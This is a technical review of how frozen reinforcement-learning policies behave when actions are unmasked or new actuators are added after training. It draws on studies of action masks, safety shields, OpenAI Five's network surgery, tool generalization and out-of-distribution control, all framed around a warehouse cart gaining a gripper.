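These tests don't measure what happens when an agent gains a new way to affect the world, such as a gripper that can close on a box. In both games the mask hid only choices that were useless at that moment, so removing it only gave the agent new ways to waste time. "Descend" was also valid on staircases during training, so the agent had already used it and learned what it was good for. µRTS is a closer match, because many squares on the far side of a large map probably never held one of the agent's units, so the mask probably blocked the agent from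 selecting them throughout training. But selecting an empty square still did nothing after the mask was removed.

### A learned replacement for the mask

Engineers often have the rules for a mask in a simulator but not on the real machine. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the mask. They added an output for each action to estimate whether it is valid in the current situation, and trained these outputs against the true rules while the true mask still restricted the agent's actions. After training, the software blocks every action with an estimated chance of being valid below 50%.

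The best agent using its own predictions as the mask scored 43.2, compared with 48.8 with the true mask. Learning to make these predictions also trained the earlier layers to distinguish valid from invalid situations, and the correlation between the features for the two fell to about 0.4.

Their result depended on which prediction errors the training penalized most. Their method weights each error by how much it would change the policy's choices, so it heavily penalizes a mistake about an action the policy strongly favors. An agent trained with a standard method that ignores the policy scored 45.0 with the true mask but only 21.2 with its own predictions.

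The predictor did not beat agents trained without a mask from the start, which scored 43.9 despite a long stretch of valid action suppression early in training. Training with a mask that will be unavailable later therefore adds little to the final score, although the predictor does provide an explicit list of permitted actions that people can inspect and correct.

A predictor of which commands are valid would not teach the cart to use its gripper. If the gripper command was invalid throughout training, the network would learn to block it everywhere. The cart would keep its driving skill but never close the gripper, even around a box it should pick up. To do better, the engineers would need examples in which closing the gripper was valid, and a driving simulator would not provide them.

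### Masks that hide dangerous actions

A mask that blocks actions because they are dangerous is called a shield. It uses a model of the surroundings to estimate the risk of each action and blocks those that are too risky. Removing a shield is more like connecting a gripper, because the restored actions have real consequences.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of Snake. At each crossing, a shield calculated each corridor's risk of leading to a collision and blocked those above 1%. After 270,000 training steps, each value-based agent played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

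| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield | 906 | 698 |
| Shield, plus a penalty for each blocked corridor | 919 | 776 |

The agents had almost the same record with the shield on. Without it, the agent trained behind a shield failed to win 302 games, compared with 130 for the agent trained without one. The unshielded agent had crashed often in training and learned to avoid crashing. The shielded agent had never crashed, so its predictions for dangerous corridors came from what the network had learned about safe ones.

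The agent got information about the blocked corridors from the penalty without entering them, but it recovered fewer than half of the lost wins. One possible reason is that the danger was harder to learn because the penalty applied to the turn into the corridor, not to the crash that might follow several steps later.

The training reward in this experiment also encouraged risk, because cutting off the other snake won the game. Agents trained with a shield learned to attempt these cut-offs and focused less on collecting apples. So a policy's overall strategy, as well as its individual actions, can come to depend on a mask. If the cart had trained with software that stopped it before every collision, it might have learned to drive fast toward shelves, and it would still do so without that software.

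In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied agents that see only part of their surroundings and are trained with a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The agents relied on the shield too much when it was switched off suddenly, but they kept behaving safely when it was phased out gradually. Gradual removal works because the agent keeps learning as the shield fades. A frozen policy can't adapt this way, however gradually the mask changes.

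Robots with continuous motor commands can have the same problem. Software called a safety filter replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained with such a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. The paper's method assumes the filter stays on after training.

### When the blocked part kept learning

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) masked rewards instead of actions. Their agent played Coup, a card game in which players may lie about which cards they hold. For each action, it separately predicted the reward from winning, from successful lies, from catching other players' lies, and from tricking others into false accusations. It multiplied each prediction by a weight, added up the results and chose the action with the highest total. In training, the weight on winning was 1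 and the other three were 0.

After training, only the weight on lies changed. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and its win rate fell steadily as the weight rose further. With negative weights, lying dropped almost to zero and the win rate hardly changed. Each setting was measured over 5,000 games.

Unblocking a part of this agent produced consistent, purposeful behavior instead of wasted steps. This happened because the agent could take every action during training, including the dishonest ones, and the network kept learning to predict the reward for lying. Only the weight on that reward was set to 0. A softmax policy with a masked action has no such stored knowledge, because neither the action nor its reward reaches the blocked part of the network.

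The cart's gripper is like the masked action, because the cart never closed a gripper or recorded what followed. The cart would be like the Coup agent only if the engineers had trained it with a working gripper, had it learn to predict the reward for picking things up, and then given that prediction a weight of 0. It would then have learned to use the gripper but would appear to ignore it, and someone could change its behavior by changing that one weight. Keane and colleagues note that their proof that the agent's predictions become accurate doesn't cover the parts with a weight of 0, so the hidden skill might be poor, and their agent did lose more games when it lied more.

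### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train an agent on a reduced set of actions, freeze it and then run it with a larger set. Atari games seem ideal for this, because they come with both a reduced and a full set of joystick positions. No published study appears to have trained an ordinary policy on the reduced set and then tested the frozen policy on the full set.

Existing studies use the two action sets differently, without unblocking actions after training. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate agents with each set on five games and compared their scores. The choice made little difference overall, but in *Enduro* the agents with all the buttons did better, even though the extra buttons had no new effects. *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning* (2022) also gave agents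 all 18 actions during training, to measure how well they apply what they learn about one action to similar ones.

Studies of new actions train and test policies on different actions, but those policies are designed to handle new actions. Jain and colleagues' policy receives a description of every action. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) reduces the number of recordings needed for each description, but still requires some. Its tests give the agent only new actions, so they measure whether the agent can use them, but not whether adding new actions to familiar ones disrupts a skill it already has.

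Atari alone would answer only part of the question, because in some games, such as Phoenix, the extra joystick positions only duplicate familiar moves. A test in those games could show disruption, but not what happens when an agent gets a new ability.

A better test would block a useful action. In Craftax, researchers could block "descend" throughout training, even on staircases, and let the agent learn everything it can on the first floor. They would then freeze the policy, unblock "descend", and measure how often the agent chooses it, how often it does so on a staircase, and how its first-floor score compares with that of the same frozen policy with "descend" still blocked.

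The test should also include other ways of handling the action during training. In one version, "descend" would be available throughout training but have no effect, even on staircases. In another, the network would have no output for "descend" until one was added after training. Each version should run with both greedy and sampled execution.

The number of seeds matters more here than in most experiments. With large random starting weights, for example, only about 23% of carts would close the gripper constantly. Huang and Ontañón, Hou and colleagues, and Zabounidis and colleagues all used four seeds. An experiment with four seeds would have a 35% chance of missing that behavior, compared with about 0.5% for one with twenty.

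## What happens when developers add actions to an agent that is already trained?

Several teams have added new actions to a trained agent, and most resumed training immediately. Their results therefore combine the agent's first attempts at using the new actions with what it learned later. Only the first attempts are comparable to the cart, whose weights no longer change, and the teams reported much less about those attempts.

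### Surgery on OpenAI Five

The best-documented case is OpenAI Five, an agent that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent's ten months of training, during which the game's publisher released new versions and the team kept adding to what the agent could observe and do. Training an agent from scratch took two months, so restarting after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Instead, the team edited the trained network about once every two weeks, a process they call surgery, and continued training.

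Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, write the requirement for a successful edit as an equation that must hold in every situation s:

F_old(X_old(s); Θ_old) = F_new(X_new(s); Θ_new)

Here F is the network's output, X(s) is the list of numbers that describes the situation to the network, and Θ is the set of weights. The edited network must give the same output as the old one, even if it has more weights and receives more information.

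Suppose the engineers add a distance sensor to the cart. Its reading enters the network through new weights, which need starting values. If a unit in the first layer computes 2 from the camera image, the sensor reads 3 and the new weight happens to be 0.5, the unit now computes 3.5, but the later layers learned to work with 2. Berner and colleagues warn that random new weights send noise through the rest of the network in this way, so the agent plays badly. If training continues, the bad play also produces large corrections to the weights, which destroy what the agent had learned. A frozen policy would not undergo these corrections, but it would keep playing badly.

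With a starting weight of zero, the unit still computes 2 whatever the sensor reads. Training can later move the weight away from zero if the reading is useful. If every new weight started at zero when a layer inside the network was widened, the new units would all be identical and training could not make them different. The team therefore gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so that the next layer ignored them at first.

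The zero method did not work for the network's memory, which the team doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units. Memory units feed back into one another, so random weights would have affected play and zero weights would have left the new units identical. The team instead used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill rating.

An added action needs a new output. Setting that output's weights to zero does not preserve the old behavior, because a logit of 0 can be high or low compared with the trained logits. A policy that picks from a list by softmax can meet Raiman and colleagues' condition exactly only if the new action has zero probability, which means the agent never uses it. Berner and colleagues accept an approximate match when a change to the actions makes an exact match impossible.

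### Handing over Buyback

A dead hero in Dota 2 normally has to wait before returning to the game, but a player can buy it back immediately with gold. For the first months of the project, hand-written rules controlled buyback for OpenAI Five. The team then tried giving the network control of buyback in all its training games at once.

The network at first made worse Buyback decisions than the rules had. Berner and colleagues don't report how often it bought back or how many games it lost as a result, so nothing more is known about how the agent used Buyback before it had learned anything about it. A bad Buyback does lasting harm because it uses up gold, unlike the useless actions in the masking experiments.

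Further training then significantly lowered OpenAI Five's overall skill. The agent learned by playing mostly against itself, so its allies and opponents misused Buyback too, and it adapted its whole strategy to those games. The team thought it would probably recover, but that it might have to repeat a large amount of training to do so.

A frozen agent would have kept misusing Buyback for as long as it controlled it. But it would not have rebuilt its strategy around the mistake, because that happened through learning. The fall in overall skill is therefore a risk of continued training, and only the poor decisions at the start carry over to the cart.

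The team solved the problem by phasing in each new action. They slowly raised the share of training games that included it from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. Most games still rewarded the old strategy while the agent learned to use the new action in the others. The Buyback change was made on December 14, 2018, according to the list of successful surgeries.

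After each surgery, the team also froze OpenAI Five's policy for several hours by setting the size of the weight updates to zero, so that the training software's internal statistics could settle. The edited agent kept playing during this time, but Berner and colleagues do not report how well. It would have had little chance to use new actions anyway, because the team initially enabled them in 0% of games whenever possible.

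The agent also played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself that were no longer being trained. The team had to edit these versions too whenever the network changed shape. Berner and colleagues write that if an edit fails to preserve their behavior exactly, "these frozen past agents will forever play worse."

The ratings also suggest that frozen versions may have played below their ability in a game with unfamiliar features. The team rated every earlier version in the final form of the game, which they acknowledge is unfair to versions that trained before some features existed. The skill curve bends at about the point where the agent got Buyback and the game received a major update, and the team believes the mismatch between the training game and the rating game contributed to the bend. The evidence doesn't separate the effect of Buyback from that of the update, which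 also changed the map and added items.

Some changes, such as new releases of the game, didn't need to be phased in. The team switched all the games over at once, and the old policy played well enough to adapt smoothly.

OpenAI Five still ended up weaker than a second agent that the team trained from scratch on the final version of the game, with the final list of actions. The second agent used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. This does not show that late-added actions caused the gap, because the second agent also avoided many other changes and experiments. But surgery evidently preserved the agent's existing skill at each step better than its ability to improve.

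### How much an agent loses by ignoring new actions

The team could have left Buyback to the rules, just as the warehouse could leave the gripper unwired. Chandak and colleagues prove a limit on what this costs. Their Theorem 1 states:

v_all − v_old ≤ γ ρ ε R_max / (1 − γ)²

On the left, v_all is the expected return of the best policy that could use every action that might ever become available, and v_old is the expected return of the best policy limited to the current actions. The terms on the right are:

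- ε, the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest one the agent already has. This assumes that every action is a point in some space where similar actions lie close together.
- ρ, which limits how fast outcomes change with distance. If two actions are a distance d apart, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ρd, adding up the differences over all possible next situations.
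- R_max, the largest size of the reward in one step, and γ, the discount factor.

The theorem as stated defines ε over only the current actions, which would make ε zero because every action is its own nearest neighbor. The proof uses the definition given here.

The proof starts with the ideal policy and replaces each action it takes with the nearest old action. Each replacement changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most ρε. These changes build up over time, which is why the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². The best policy on the old actions does at least as well as this imitation, so its loss is no larger.

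With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 380. Suppose the cart's makers add a second forward command that is slightly slower than the first, and the two commands' probabilities of what happens next differ by 0.01 in total. If no other possible action is further from the cart's current ones, ignoring the new command lowers the return by at most 380 × 0.01 = 3.8 points. The return can lie anywhere between −20 and 20, so the limit is loose but informative.

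The gripper is different because closing it around a box leaves the cart holding the box, which no driving command ever does. The total difference between two sets of outcomes with no overlap is 2, the largest possible, so ρε is at least 2 and the limit is at least 760 points. But two policies can never differ by more than 40 points here, so the theorem provides no information about the gripper. The theorem is uninformative here whenever ρε exceeds about 0.105.

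Chandak and colleagues assume that similar actions have similar effects because, without an assumption like this, they see very little hope of using past experience when new actions arrive. They don't expect their learning method to work well for new actions unrelated to old ones.

The theorem covers a frozen cart only if the cart already drives as well as possible with its four commands and the gripper stays unwired and does not affect its driving. The theorem does not limit the damage a cart can do by sending commands to the gripper, because v_old is the return of a policy that never uses a new action.

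Chandak and colleagues also tested what retraining adds. In a maze, an agent moved by switching eight actuators on or off, which gives 256 combinations. They split these at random into five equal sets, started the agent with one set and added the others in stages. One agent received new output weights for each new set, kept its old weights and continued learning. It preserved its old policy well but gained little from the new actions. Their own method performed almost twice as well as this agent on the tasks they tried.

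That method splits the policy into two parts. One part chooses a point in the space of actions, and the other finds an available action to match it. When new actions arrive, the agent tries actions at random, observes how each changes its situation and updates the matching part. This step needs no reward, so it takes much less experience than relearning the task. The agent then resumes ordinary training.

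Chandak and colleagues expect performance to drop when an agent gets new actions, because it has no information about when to use them and may try them at the wrong moments. They illustrate the drop with a sketch of a typical learning curve but do not measure it for a frozen agent. The maze is also easier than the gripper case. A random fifth of the 256 combinations almost certainly includes at least one that switches on each of the eight actuators, so the later actions were new combinations of motors the agent had already used.

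### Replacing a new action with the nearest familiar one

Jain and colleagues provide the clearest test of how an ordinary policy handles new actions without retraining. Their main environment is a physics puzzle called CREATE, in which an agent places tools such as ramps, trampolines and fans on a screen to steer a ball to a goal. The agent trains with about half of the 2,111 tools. Each tool's description is a list of 128 numbers based on recordings of a ball hitting the tool.

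Jain and colleagues trained a standard policy with one output for each training tool, then tested it with only new tools available. Software replaced each tool the policy chose with the new tool that had the most similar list of numbers. The policy did well with its training tools and poorly with the new ones. They explain that the most similar tool by this measure may not serve the same purpose in the puzzle.

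This is like connecting the cart's gripper to an existing output, since the network has no input that would reveal the substitution. The test is easier than the cart's because every new tool resembles an old one in some way, but harder because the old tools are gone, while the cart keeps all its driving commands.

Jain and colleagues' own policy, which scores each available tool from its description, did much better on new tools with its weights unchanged. Three features of its training helped. Each training game offered only a random selection of tools, so the policy could not rely on particular ones. An entropy bonus encouraged it to try many tools. The researchers also kept the version that did best on a separate group of tools that they used neither for training nor for the final test.

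The policy trained without the random selection did better in training but worse on new tools. A good training score is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will handle new actions, even when its network can accept them.

The scoring policy's success fell gradually as the new tools differed more from the old ones and made up a larger share of the selection. When the researchers trained it on some classes of tools (ramps and cannons) and tested it on others (fans and conveyor belts), it still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles. In a separate tower-stacking task, it did poorly with unfamiliar classes of shape, and the researchers suggest that it had seen too few classes in training. A driving cart with four commands offers far less variety than either task.

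### What retraining costs

On one of the CREATE tasks, Jain and colleagues also measured how many training steps other policies needed to match the scoring policy, which received no further training. A policy trained from scratch with the new tools took around 3 million steps. An ordinary policy that had learned the task with the old tools took more than 1 million after the researchers replaced its last layer with random weights.

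The ordinary policy started so far behind because its last layer had been replaced with a random one. Its earlier layers still computed useful features of the puzzle, but the new layer did not connect them to sensible choices. If the researchers had frozen the network then, its tool choices would have been arbitrary. For the cart, a million steps at ten decisions a second would be about 28 hours of nonstop driving. The comparison between the puzzle and the cart is rough, because the engineers would add one output and keep the four that already work.

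Leaving aside policies that adapt through their memory, the only agents in these studies that used new actions well without retraining were those that received information about the actions as an input.

### Where adaptation stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that a frozen policy's success with new tools depends heavily on the quality of the information it gets about them. When *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* gave Jain and colleagues' method only five to nine recordings of each tool, the frozen policy reached the goal in at most 5% of games across three puzzles. The researchers' own method, designed for scarce recordings, reached it in at most 23%.

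*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* describes an experiment in which agents were given new moves in a small grid world. The agents first learned to reach a target with three moves: turn left, turn right and go forward. The researchers later allowed five moves and then seven, adding sideways and diagonal steps. They scored each agent on forward transfer, which is how much training on an earlier set of moves raises the return on a later set before the agent trains with it. An agent with no special preparation, which just kept training from one set to the next, scored 0.48.

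A positive score means the agent kept at least some of its skill with the larger set of moves, but it may not have used any of the new ones, because the three old moves were still available and were enough to reach the target. The network also had outputs for all seven moves from the start, so the test is closer to a case of spare outputs than to one where engineers add outputs after training.

An agent can also ignore an action that would help it. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) trained agents to cross a grid to a goal worth 100 points. The agents used a table of predicted rewards instead of a neural network. After 300 practice runs, the researchers added a jump over obstacles that allowed a shorter route. A standard agent kept using its old route. The researchers' proposed method sets the jump's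 predicted reward to zero everywhere at first and makes the agent explore again, and an agent using it found the shorter route.

The standard agent was still learning, but by then it rarely tried any action except the one it rated highest. Its predictions along a successful route are positive, so a frozen agent that always took the action with the highest prediction would also ignore a jump whose prediction starts at zero. The researchers show the result as a map of the agents' preferred moves and give no score for the standard agent in this experiment.

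Developers still use the zero-initialization method from OpenAI Five. *Relation Before Action* (2026) describes a small add-on network, called an adapter, that adjusts the logits of an existing robot policy. The adapter's last layer starts at zero, so it leaves the logits unchanged until someone trains it. This avoids the problem with zero-weight outputs because the adapter only adjusts existing logits and doesn't add a new one to compete with them.

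The largest change since Jain and colleagues' work is that developers can now describe the actions in ordinary text. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) tests vision-language models, networks trained on large amounts of images and text. Given a written explanation of a robot's commands, one of these models, Qwen-3.8-27B, carried out handling tasks without any demonstrations of them. Robot policies that had learned from recorded demonstrations needed about 30 more demonstrations per task to match it. Even after 50, their success dropped clearly when the objects or positions changed, while the vision-language model kept most of its performance.

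A model of this kind could take a paragraph about a new gripper as input and might use the gripper competently on the first day, with its weights frozen. The cart's network takes only a camera image, so it cannot receive a written description.

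## Can a new actuator break behaviour the policy had already learned?

A new actuator can break a policy's skill without changing its weights or old outputs. Suppose the cart closes its gripper on a box. The box hides part of the camera image, so the network computes its driving commands from images unlike those in training. The box also adds weight to the front, so the same command turns the cart less than it used to. Each mistake takes the cart further from the situations it trained in, which makes its next command likely to be worse. A skill is brittle if a small change like this makes it fail completely instead of getting slightly worse.

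Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, describes this loop for neural networks in control systems generally. Once a network takes control, its actions change the situations it meets, so they no longer match its training data. He distinguishes the error in what the network learned, the error that appears when it takes over, and the continuing error in following the target. He proposes letting the network keep learning slowly during use, which a frozen policy can't do.

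### A worked example with one variable

Let x be the cart's distance from the middle of the aisle. Suppose that without steering this distance grows by 20% at every step, as it might for someone reversing a trailer. Then

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + v(t)

where u is the policy's steering command and v is the sideways push from the new actuator, which was zero during training. The policy learned the rule u = −0.8x. With no new actuator, the next distance is 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x, so an error of 1 shrinks to 0.4, then 0.16, then 0.064.

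If the gripper drags the cart sideways by a constant amount c at every step, the cart settles where x = 0.4x + c, which gives x = 1.67c. The policy steers against the drag but never brings the cart back to center, because it steers only when the cart is off center.

If the push is random noise instead, as with a sampled gripper command, x fluctuates around zero. Each step keeps 0.4² = 0.16 of the old variance and adds the noise variance, so the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − 0.16) = 1.19 times the noise variance. The trained rule still works well under both kinds of push, and the error in x is proportional to the size of the push.

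The dangerous case is a push that depends on the cart's position. An output added after training computes its command from the same features as the driving outputs, so it may well vary with x. Let v = kx, where k combines the output's weights with the actuator's strength. The next distance is (0.4 + k)x, and the error shrinks only if 0.4 + k lies between −1 and 1. If k is above 0.6, the cart drifts away. At k = 0.7, the error grows by 10% per step and is about ten times as large after 24 steps. If k is below −1.4, the cart overshoots the middle by more each time.

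If k comes from a standard normal distribution, it is above 0.6 about 27% of the time and below −1.4 about 8% of the time, so about 36% of random gains make the system unstable. Another 29% lie between −0.8 and 0 and make the cart settle faster than before. The rest make it settle more slowly but keep the system stable.

Small gains, from small starting weights or a weak actuator, make instability much less likely. With a typical gain of 0.3 instead of 1, only about 2% of carts become unstable. Instability becomes more likely with more variables. Suppose the system has ten variables that each shrink by the same factor of 0.4, and the actuator pushes all of them with equal strength. Stability then depends on the sum of ten random gains, and about 75% of systems become unstable.

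### How networks respond to unfamiliar inputs

The example assumes the steering rule holds however far the cart strays, but a network learns its rule only for the positions that came up in training. *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies policies whose inputs exceed their training range, notes that a linear last layer doesn't make the whole policy linear. The paper's upper bound on the error outside that range depends on how wrong the policy already is at the edge and how quickly its slope can change beyond it.

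Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks respond to unfamiliar inputs in a more orderly way than the erratic, highly confident one many researchers had believed in. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, then tested them on changed inputs, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by training a small separate model to distinguish them from the training inputs.

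As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs approached a constant. This constant was usually close to the single output that would give the lowest average training error if used for all inputs. For a classifier, that output is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a network that predicts a number, it is the average of the target values.

Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the layers of the network. Training leaves each layer sensitive only to the feature combinations that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside this set, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. The researchers calculated the output that the biases alone would produce and found it was close to the best constant answer.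 They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that the signal from unfamiliar inputs can easily collapse when the network is deep and wide.

Some unfamiliar inputs, however, trigger a strong response and move the outputs away from the constant. Images of digits altered to fool a classifier did this, producing a stronger signal than normal images. Random speckles on photographs of faces had a similar effect on a network that estimates age, which predicted higher ages as the speckles increased. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A box in the gripper could also trigger a strong response in the cart's policy, because a box close to the camera may look like a shelf directly ahead.

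In these experiments, no network's output changed its next input. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning, value-based learning and policy gradients to future work. The closest they came was a task in which a network could name the object in an image or decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining earned nothing.

One network learned to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes and for declining to answer. Naming any one class earned −3.5 on average, so the constant prediction the network reverted to favored declining, and it declined more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name objects, almost never declined. Reverting to a constant is therefore cautious only if the constant favors a cautious action.

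### A constant command in a closed loop

If a cart learned by copying a human driver, its most common command would probably be "forward". If its outputs reverted to the training average in an unfamiliar aisle, and it always chose the most probable command, it would keep driving forward. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the output it would revert to is harder to predict, because training provides no set of correct commands to average.

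The one-variable system shows why a constant command can be dangerous. Suppose the network outputs u = −0.8x while x is between −1 and 1, and 0, the average of its training commands, outside that range. With a constant push of 0.5, the cart settles at x = 0.83, where the trained rule still works. With a push of 0.7, the trained rule would settle the cart at 1.17, but the network stops following that rule beyond 1. Starting from x = 0, the cart moves to 0.70, 0.98, 1.09, 2.01, 3.11 and 4.43, and keeps moving away because the network no longer steers it back.

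So a push just below 0.6 causes a modest, steady error, while a push just above it causes a total loss of control, which makes the failure brittle. Real networks revert gradually, so the change would be less sudden. The outcome also depends on the machine, since a constant of zero is safe for a wheeled cart that stands still when it receives zero commands, but a walking robot would fall over.

A shrinking signal also changes how often a cart that samples its commands uses its gripper. Suppose the trained cart has logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0 for its driving commands, and a new "close gripper" output with zero weights. The gripper command then has a probability of 0.24%. If the network's last layer has no biases and an unfamiliar image halves all the features, the logits also halve and the probability rises to 3.8%. If the features shrink to a tenth of their original size, it rises to 16%. The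 least familiar images would give all five commands probabilities close to 20%.

Closing the gripper could therefore make the next closing more likely, since a closed gripper or a held box makes the image less familiar. A greedy cart would not show this effect, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves "forward" the highest. Biases in the last layer would change the exact numbers. No published experiment appears to have tested for this feedback in a policy with a new output.

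### Recent tests on control policies

Tests from 2026 confirm that control policies get worse in unfamiliar conditions, but they mostly measure success or error, which doesn't show whether the commands approach a constant. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) compared robot policies that produce commands by refining random noise in steps. All could do well when the robot started from positions like those in training. As the starting positions moved further away, two standard types succeeded much less often. The paper's own type, whose network is restricted so that its output is always the slope of a single learned function, held up better. How a policy fails outside its training range therefore depends partly on the network's design.

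*Neural-ESO* (2026) tested controllers for landing a flying vehicle. Near the ground, the air pushes back in complicated ways, and one controller used a trained network to predict this push. When landing near a slope, which the network had never encountered, the vehicle oscillated much more and settled with a larger error than in normal landings. A second controller, which also measured the remaining disturbance and corrected for it, still landed successfully. Limiting how quickly the network's output could change further improved landings near the slope but made the network less accurate in normal conditions.

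*ADAPT* (2026) tests a real counterpart of the constant push by putting an unfamiliar 4 kg load in one hand of a humanoid robot. A policy that relied only on the robot's internal sensors leaned toward the loaded side and drifted further sideways as the load increased, much as the offset of 1.67c grows with c. Another policy, which also received an estimate of the outside force, walked straighter than the first at every load. The loaded hand is a good stand-in for a gripper holding a box, and the result suggests that a skill can weaken gradually as well as collapse.

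Running the cart's network on recorded images may not be a reliable way to spot trouble in advance. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) trained robot policies on position readings with random errors of up to 24 mm, to make them less sensitive to faulty sensors. The training seemed to work on recorded data, but when the policies controlled the robot, none kept this protection against a lasting error of 10 mm.

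The paper also compared 16 policies on a task called Can. The policies whose commands changed least with reading errors on recorded data succeeded least often when they controlled the robot, even with perfect readings. All 16 learned from demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, but for a frozen policy of either type, the inputs that its own commands produce differ from recorded inputs.

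### Simulated animals with extra legs

*NerveNet*, a study of networks that can control bodies of different shapes, has the closest test of a new actuator on an ordinary policy. The study trained a standard network to run with a simulated six-legged centipede, where it earned an average reward of about 2,790, and then ran it on a centipede with eight legs. The study kept all the trained weights and set the new ones to zero, much as OpenAI did when it enlarged its Dota agent, so the network still responded to the old legs' sensors exactly as before.

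With no further training, the average reward fell to 21, compared with −46 for a policy that moved at random. The standard network travelled 88 simulator units on average, while the researchers' design travelled more than 10,600. With the eight-legged body's two back legs disabled, the standard network still got a reward of only 37.

Simulated snakes gave a similar result. When the researchers extended a three-part snake to four parts, the standard network with zero weights earned −30, while random movement earned about −14. On longer snakes, the standard network beat random movement but earned at most 115. The researchers' own design earned between 256 and 352 on all the snakes. A score of 350 counts as solving the task with three parts.

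The zero weights kept the old policy intact, but the centipede could no longer run, because its two extra legs changed how the same commands moved its body. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new motors, since the body also became longer and heavier. Adding a small gripper to a cart changes the cart much less than adding two legs changes a centipede.

The researchers' own design did better because it uses the same weights for all parts of the same type, instead of a separate set for every motor. It treats the body as a network of connected parts, in which neighboring parts exchange information. A new leg therefore uses weights already trained on other legs. This wouldn't help the cart, which has no other gripper whose weights the new one could use.

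### Humanoid robots with different joints

*H-Zero* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested walking policies in simulation on 11 humanoids and three four-legged robots walking upright. Each score is the fraction of the full test for which the robot kept walking. A policy trained only on the H1 humanoid scored 1.00 on the H1 and 0.99 on its successor, the H1-2, which is 30% heavier. It scored between 0.04 and 0.28 on the nine other humanoids and between 0.03 and 0.12 on the four-legged robots.

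The two successes show that extra weight alone needn't break a walking skill. The H1 and H1-2 have five joints in each leg, while the other nine humanoids have six. The policy has 12 outputs for leg joints, so two of them apparently moved nothing on the H1 during training but controlled joints on those nine humanoids. This is almost exactly like connecting a spare output to a motor after training.

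But the other robots also differ from the H1 in size, proportions and motor strength, and the policy did just as badly on the four-legged robots, which have fewer joints. So we can't tell from the scores how much of the effect came from the newly connected outputs and how much from the changed body. Testing a policy trained on the H1 on the same robot with one extra joint in each leg would separate the two.

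The table shows the scores after training on more robots. None of the four test robots was in any training set, and the last column gives the average score across all robots missing from that row's training set.

| Robots in training | H1-2 | Atom | T1 | Adam | Average on unfamiliar robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| H1, N1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
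| H1, N1, GR1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| H1, N1, G1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| H1, N1, G1, A1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Adding just the N1, a smaller humanoid with six joints per leg, raised the scores on Atom and T1 from nearly zero to nearly perfect. This fits the idea that the policy needed experience with the sixth joint, though the N1 also gave it experience with a smaller body. After that, the results are erratic, so a good score on one unfamiliar body is weak evidence of a good score on another. Adding the G1 lowered the score on T1 from 0.99 to 0.48 but raised the score on Adam from 0.12 to 0.85. The A1 has four legs, and part of the jump in the last row comes from better scores on the two other four-legged robots.

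Giving the policy a description of each robot's body as input lowered the average score on unfamiliar robots from 0.58 to 0.41. With only three robots in training, the descriptions formed separate clusters, and a new robot's description was itself an unfamiliar input. Information about an actuator helps only if the policy has trained on enough different descriptions to use it. Even the policies with good average scores were often jerky on real robots they had not trained on. They drifted from the target speed and became unstable at fast walking speeds.

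### Training on hundreds of bodies

Joint descriptions do work when there are many more bodies to train on. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs and kept a fifth of them for testing. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of the other robots, then trained one network to imitate all of those policies. The network computes each joint's command from a description of that joint, so it can control any number of joints.

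Training on all the training robots instead of 5% of them could double the reward on unfamiliar robots of the same type. The gains leveled off at around 100 training robots for four- and six-legged machines but continued for humanoids, which are harder to balance. Collecting more data from the same few robots soon stopped helping. Networks trained on only one of the three types earned between a fifth and a half as much reward on the mixed test set as the network trained on all three.

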